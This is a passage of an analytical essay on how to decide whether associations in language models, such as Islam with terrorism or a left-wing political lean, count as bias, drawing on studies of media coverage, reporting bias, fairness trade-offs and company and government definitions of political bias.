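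Johnson's main example is a program that predicts whether people are good with computers. It finds the five people in its data who are closest in age to a new person, and gives that person the label most of the five have. The program contains no rule about old people, but if most of the older people in its data are bad with computers, it will label new ones the same way. Nobody objects when the same method tells skis from snowboards by their length and width.

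A program may learn from its data that older people are worse with computers. The data could show this pattern because the developer collected them in an unrepresentative place, such as a library on the day it was teaching care home residents to use social media. The person who labelled the data may have been prejudiced. Or older people may really be worse with computers on average, possibly because society has treated them unfairly. The program works the same way in all three cases, so tracing an association to the data isn't enough to tell what, if anything, is wrong with it. A better sample would fix only the first problem.

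### Harm from a faithful copy

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. They found that the papers' motivations were often vague or inconsistent, and that the measurements often didn't match those motivations. They argue that analysing bias always involves a value judgment, so researchers should state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

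If bias is judged by harm, an association can be a bias even when it accurately reflects the training text. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are. Because European-American names lie closer to pleasant words, a review that names a European-American actor gets a higher rating than the same review with an African-American name. The program has learned this association accurately from its text, but the difference in ratings has nothing to do with the film. A similar program could rate a hotel lower because a guest's review mentions the mosque next door.

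A model that faithfully copies an attitude from its training text can also strengthen that attitude in society. Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, point out that a model's output can reach many more people than the original writers did. Repetition makes people more likely to believe a claim, and some of those people will write text that developers use to train the next model. A model with the same asymmetry as its training text could therefore make the next model's training text more asymmetric. This is plausible, but Deery and Bailey don't measure the size of the effect.

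The harm in these examples comes from what a system does. Hidden vectors that never affect an output harm nobody, and Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames shows that a model can contain a strong association that barely affects its decisions. For anyone who defines bias by harm, a lopsided win rate is a reason to look for harm but can't establish it.

People also disagree about what is harmful. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, call bias and fairness "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people understand them in several, sometimes conflicting, ways. When GPT 5.4 warned someone about the shunning of former Jehovah's Witnesses, a former member might have called the warning useful and a current member might have called it prejudiced, and measuring the model can't show which of them is right.

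### What people leave out of their writing

A text can also be a poor sample of the world. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports that "murdered" appears 2.8 million times in about a trillion words of web text, while "breathed" appears 0.7 million times. The paper uses the term "reporting bias" for this kind of gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Writers leave out what readers already know and focus on what will interest readers.

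Gordon and Van Durme compare mentions of crashes in the web text with the number of crashes in the United States in 2006. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

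The web text also covers other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing the rows. A plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Someone who judged by counting mentions would conclude that planes crash more often than motorcycles.

News coverage of religion has the same problem. Most Friday prayers and Sunday services pass without incident and go unreported, while an attack by one worshipper can produce hundreds of articles. A model could match those articles perfectly and still greatly overestimate how often worshippers are violent.

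### Coverage of terrorist attacks

For Islam and terrorism, researchers have counted both the attacks and the news coverage. *Why Do Some Terrorist Attacks Receive More Media Attention Than Others?* (Kearns, Betus and Lemieux, 2019) uses 3,541 articles from US newspapers and CNN's website about 136 attacks in the United States between 2006 and 2015. Muslims carried out 17 of the attacks (12.5%), and those attacks received 50.4% of the coverage, or about 105 articles per attack, compared with 15 for the others.

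Some of this difference has other causes, since attacks get more coverage when they kill more people, target the government, or lead to an arrest. After adjusting for these factors, attacks by Muslims still received 357% more coverage. This estimate is rough because it depends on 17 attacks, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from about twice to about ten times the coverage of other attacks. The difference drops to between 214% and 233% in versions of the analysis that also adjust for whether both the attacker and the group are unknown, among other factors. Leaving out the two most covered attacks, the Boston Marathon bombing and the Fort Hood shooting, raises the 357% estimate slightly, to 369%.

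So the share of articles about attacks by Muslims was four times the share of attacks committed by Muslims. But Muslims made up only about 0.9% of the US population in 2014, so 12.5% of attacks is well above their share of the population. By this comparison, the coverage exaggerated a real difference, and a model that did not link Islam with terrorism at all would also be inaccurate.

Anyone who calls the association between "Muslim" and "terrorist" accurate also has to say which claim it stands for. "Many of the terrorists in the news are Muslims" is very different from "many Muslims are terrorists". The second is far from true, since the 17 attacks took place over ten years in a country with nearly three million Muslims. But the cosine and PMI of two words are the same in both directions, so a high value fits either claim.

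### The tone of news about Muslims

*Media portrayals of Muslims* (Bleich and van der Veen, 2018) measured the tone of 853,839 articles from 17 US newspapers between 1996 and 2015 by counting positive and negative words from eight published word lists. On its scale, a representative sample of newspaper articles has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Group mentioned | Tone of whole articles | Tone of sentences naming the group | Articles with words such as "terrorist" or "radical" |
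|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | −0.83 | −1.10 | Over 48% |
| Hindus | −0.06 | −0.02 | 24% |
| Jews | 0.05 | 0.06 | 17% |
| Catholics | 0.18 | 0.35 | Under 6% |

The average article that mentioned Muslims was more negative than 81% of the representative sample. In a later book, *Covering Muslims* (2021), Bleich and van der Veen report the same pattern in Britain, Canada and Australia, so adding newspapers from those countries wouldn't balance a training text.

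Bad news explains part of the difference. Articles about Muslims were 0.95 more negative than articles about the other three groups. After Bleich and van der Veen accounted for extremism, foreign settings, the type of newspaper and the period after September 11, 2001, the gap was still 0.65. They conclude that negative events can't fully explain the tone. But they count an article as being about extremism only if it contains one of five word stems, and as foreign only if it names no American place. A report on the war in Iraq that mentions Washington but not terrorists would count as neither, so some of the remaining 0.65 probably comes from war reporting.

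Text can also have a negative tone without being hostile. One of their example sentences, about Bosnian Muslims who demand to return to a town held by Serbs, scores −1. A model could learn to place "Muslim" near negative words by training on sympathetic articles, hostile ones or plain reports of a war.

Patterns in the text also depend on who wrote it. Deery and Bailey report the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) that training text leaves out marginalised people, so models are inaccurate even about how people use language. The audit of C4 gives this a little support, since the gap in sentiment between "Jewish" and "Arab" disappeared in the articles from Al Jazeera.

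### When accuracy rules out equal treatment

Accuracy and equal treatment would conflict even if the text were perfectly representative. Johnson cites a 2016 mathematical result about programs that assign probabilities. If a trait is more common in one group than in another, and the program can't predict it perfectly, then the program can't both assign correct probabilities for each group and give the same average score to members of the two groups who are alike in having or lacking the trait.

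Suppose a program estimates how likely an article is to mention extremism, and it knows only which religion the article mentions. In the newspaper figures, the correct probabilities are about 48% for Muslims and 6% for Catholics. The program would therefore give 48% to a report on a mosque's bake sale and 6% to a report on a church's bake sale, although neither mentions extremism. Giving every article 27% would treat the two bake sales equally, but the probabilities would be wrong for both religions.

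The conflict shrinks as the program gets more information. A program given the whole article doesn't need to guess from the religion. This suggests that associations do the most harm when a model has little other information, as in UnQover's questions about which of two men looked like a criminal.

### Removing the association or correcting the answer

Deery and Bailey distinguish descriptive accuracy, representing things as they are, from normative correctness, representing them as they ought to be. They imagine a camera that blurs out anything immoral. Its pictures would not show robberies, so they would be useless for catching a robber. Deery and Bailey see a similar dilemma in language models, where removing associations discards information that may be useful, including for ethical purposes, but keeping them risks spreading prejudice.

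For example, removing the link between Jews and the old antisemitic story that they secretly control the world would improve a model's score on a test like Dutta and colleagues', but it could also make the model worse at recognising the story when someone hints at it.

Removing a bias is difficult because of what Johnson calls the proxy problem. If a lender stops a program from using race, the program can use postcodes instead, since many neighbourhoods are racially homogeneous. For a religion, the proxies might include first names, foods, clothes and cities. Deleting the word "Muslim" or a single direction in the model's representations would leave most of them in place. Removing every proxy would also remove much of the model's information about names, foods and cities.

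Deery and Bailey therefore prefer to leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs, much as some orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen instead of trying to rid the judges of prejudice. How much to correct depends on the task. Transcription software has to record a sexist sentence exactly as spoken. But a photograph has many accurate captions, so captioning software can easily avoid the sexist ones.

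Their Google Translate example is less of a dilemma than the others. The program translated a sentence about John's brother, a nurse, into Turkish, which uses the same pronoun for men and women. When it translated the result back, the brother had become "she". Associating nurses with women is usually accurate, but the translation was wrong about this nurse. Giving more weight to "brother" would have made the translation both fairer and more accurate, without removing that association.

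Correcting outputs also has a weakness, because someone has to anticipate the harmful ones. The models tested in *ImplicitBBQ* showed less bias when a question named a group than when it only hinted at the group. Corrections that work for direct questions about Muslims may therefore fail when a prompt mentions only a headscarf.

### Can accuracy produce a political lean?

Some people defend left-leaning models by arguing that the models are simply accurate. If one side makes more false claims about a topic, a model that rejects false claims will reject that side's claims more often. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained on facts learned to prefer left-wing statements, which is consistent with this argument.

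For factual claims, a researcher can test whether a model's political lean is a bias by comparing its errors on each side, rather than the number of claims it accepts. Suppose the researcher collects 100 claims typical of the left, of which 70 are true, and 100 typical of the right, of which 50 are true. A perfectly accurate model accepts 70 claims from the left and 50 from the right. A second model accepts 80 and 40, because it also believes 10 false claims from the left and rejects 10 true ones from the right. Both models agree with the left more often, but only the second makes errors that favour the left.

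Elbouanani and colleagues came close to this design when they tested politicians' names. They found a lean toward left-wing and centrist politicians, which accuracy can't explain because the differences between names were errors.

The test still depends on who chooses the claims, because a researcher could make either side look less truthful by picking topics on which it is often wrong. And many political disagreements aren't about facts. No statistic shows whether the state should tax inheritances, so accuracy can't justify a model's support for such a tax.

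Evidence from truth probes needs similar caution. Kozlowski and colleagues' probe results for typical liberal claims changed with the model's persona. A persona doesn't affect whether a claim is true, so the probes can't have been measuring only truth.

### Neutrality at different levels

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that complete neutrality is impossible and not always desirable. People disagree about what is neutral, and training text, algorithms and users all introduce biases. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, the paper treats neutrality as a matter of degree. It proposes eight techniques for getting closer to it, which apply at the level of a single answer, all the answers of one system, or all the AI models that people use.

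A set of outputs can be balanced overall even when individual texts or models are not. DeepSeek's texts in the Swedish writing test were often one-sided, although its average position was moderate. In the conversion study, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 leaned in opposite directions on Buddhism, but that balance doesn't help someone who asks only one of them.

Neutrality can also conflict with accuracy. An answer that gave equal space to arguments for and against the claim that the climate is warming would be neutral but misleading.

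### Definitions that companies, governments and users apply

AI companies have to turn these arguments into tests. OpenAI's October 2025 definition of political bias lists five faults in an answer: presenting political opinions as ChatGPT's own, emphasising one side of an issue that has several, intensifying a user's political slant, dismissing a user's viewpoint, and refusing a political question without good reason. Anthropic's November 2025 test compares answers to paired prompts from opposing sides and checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

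The two tests can give different results. A model that gave every user an equally one-sided essay supporting that user's position would do well on Anthropic's main comparison, since both sides get the same help. But under OpenAI's definition, it might be intensifying each user's slant.

The US government's definition of bias is in a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers language models that federal agencies buy. Its two principles are that models must be truthful when users ask for facts and must be ideologically neutral. Under the second principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

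Because that rule includes the word "intentionally", a lean that a developer added on purpose in post-training would violate it, but the same lean absorbed unnoticed from web text apparently wouldn't. The unnoticed lean could still violate the principle of truthfulness if it made answers false. None of the other definitions here depends on the developer's intentions.

Another approach is to ask users. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left, and Republicans saw a stronger lean. The Democrats' agreement is informative because we might expect people to see slant only in views they dislike. But readers may also see slant in an accurate answer they find unwelcome, so perceived slant isn't enough to show that an answer is biased.

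| Definition | What makes an answer biased | Does the source of the lean matter? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One of five listed faults | No |
| Anthropic | Opposing sides get unequal treatment | No |
| US executive order | It is untruthful, or the developer intentionally made it partisan | Yes, for partisanship |
| Users' perception | Readers see a slant | No |

All four definitions concern answers, so a political asymmetry in the hidden vectors that never affected an answer wouldn't count as bias under any of them.

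### One religious and one political asymmetry

Two earlier results show how much the judgment that a pattern is a bias depends on the standard used. Garg and colleagues measured a link between Islam and terrorism in word vectors trained on New York Times articles from 1988 to 2005, and GPT-J had a 71.3% win rate for left-wing over right-wing ideologies. Researchers know the training text in both cases, but nobody has yet made all the comparisons needed to decide firmly whether either pattern is a bias.

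| Yardstick | Islam and terrorism in the New York Times vectors | Left-wing ideologies in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Biased against Islam | Biased toward the left |
| Training text | Probably the right direction, size unknown | Probably the right direction, size unknown |
| The world | Depends on which fact one chooses | No fact to compare it with |
| Public opinion | Depends on whom one asks | Depends on whom one asks |

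The equal-treatment standard requires the least evidence. For the newspaper vectors, a researcher would check that the words for Islam and Christianity match in kind and frequency. GPT-J's win rate is higher than chance would normally produce, but a researcher would still need to check the right-wing list for disreputable ideologies and try the probe on neutral groups. Showing that the text contained the same pattern wouldn't change either conclusion, because this standard doesn't depend on where the pattern came from.

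To compare a model with its training text, the researcher has to measure both in the same units. For the newspaper, this means counting how often terrorism words appear near words for each religion and comparing the result with the dot products of the vectors. The vectors can exaggerate associations in the text, as Ethayarajh and colleagues' results for gender stereotypes show.

GPT-J is harder to judge because nobody has measured how warmly the Pile describes each ideology, though it contains more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. A researcher could have readers rate the warmth of a sample of passages about every ideology on the list, average the ratings for each ideology, and calculate a win rate over the same pairs used for the probe. A result well below 71% would mean that GPT-J amplifies the pattern.

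A strong link between Islam and terrorism in the vectors can be accurate or exaggerated, depending on whether the researcher counts deaths or attacks. Kearns and colleagues' figures come from a slightly later period, but if coverage was similar in Garg and colleagues' years, vectors trained on it would overstate the share of attacks that Muslims carried out. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, far more than all other terrorist attacks in the United States in those years, so a very strong link would be accurate if the researcher counted deaths. Neither count supports the claim that a given Muslim is likely to be a terrorist. The researcher should choose what to count before looking at the vectors.

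There is no such fact to check GPT-J's win rate against. To use this standard, a researcher has to compare errors on factual claims instead, which tests something other than the win rate.

Measuring public opinion requires a survey. Respondents could answer the probe's question about each pair of ideologies, which would produce a win rate comparable with GPT-J's. American Democrats and Republicans would presumably give very different results, so the model might be to the left of the public but to the right of Democrats. For Islam and terrorism, respondents could rate how strongly they associate each religion with terrorism. But Bleich and van der Veen cite a survey in which more Americans said they learned about Muslims from the media than from any other source. If the public agreed with the vectors, the same newspapers might have shaped both.
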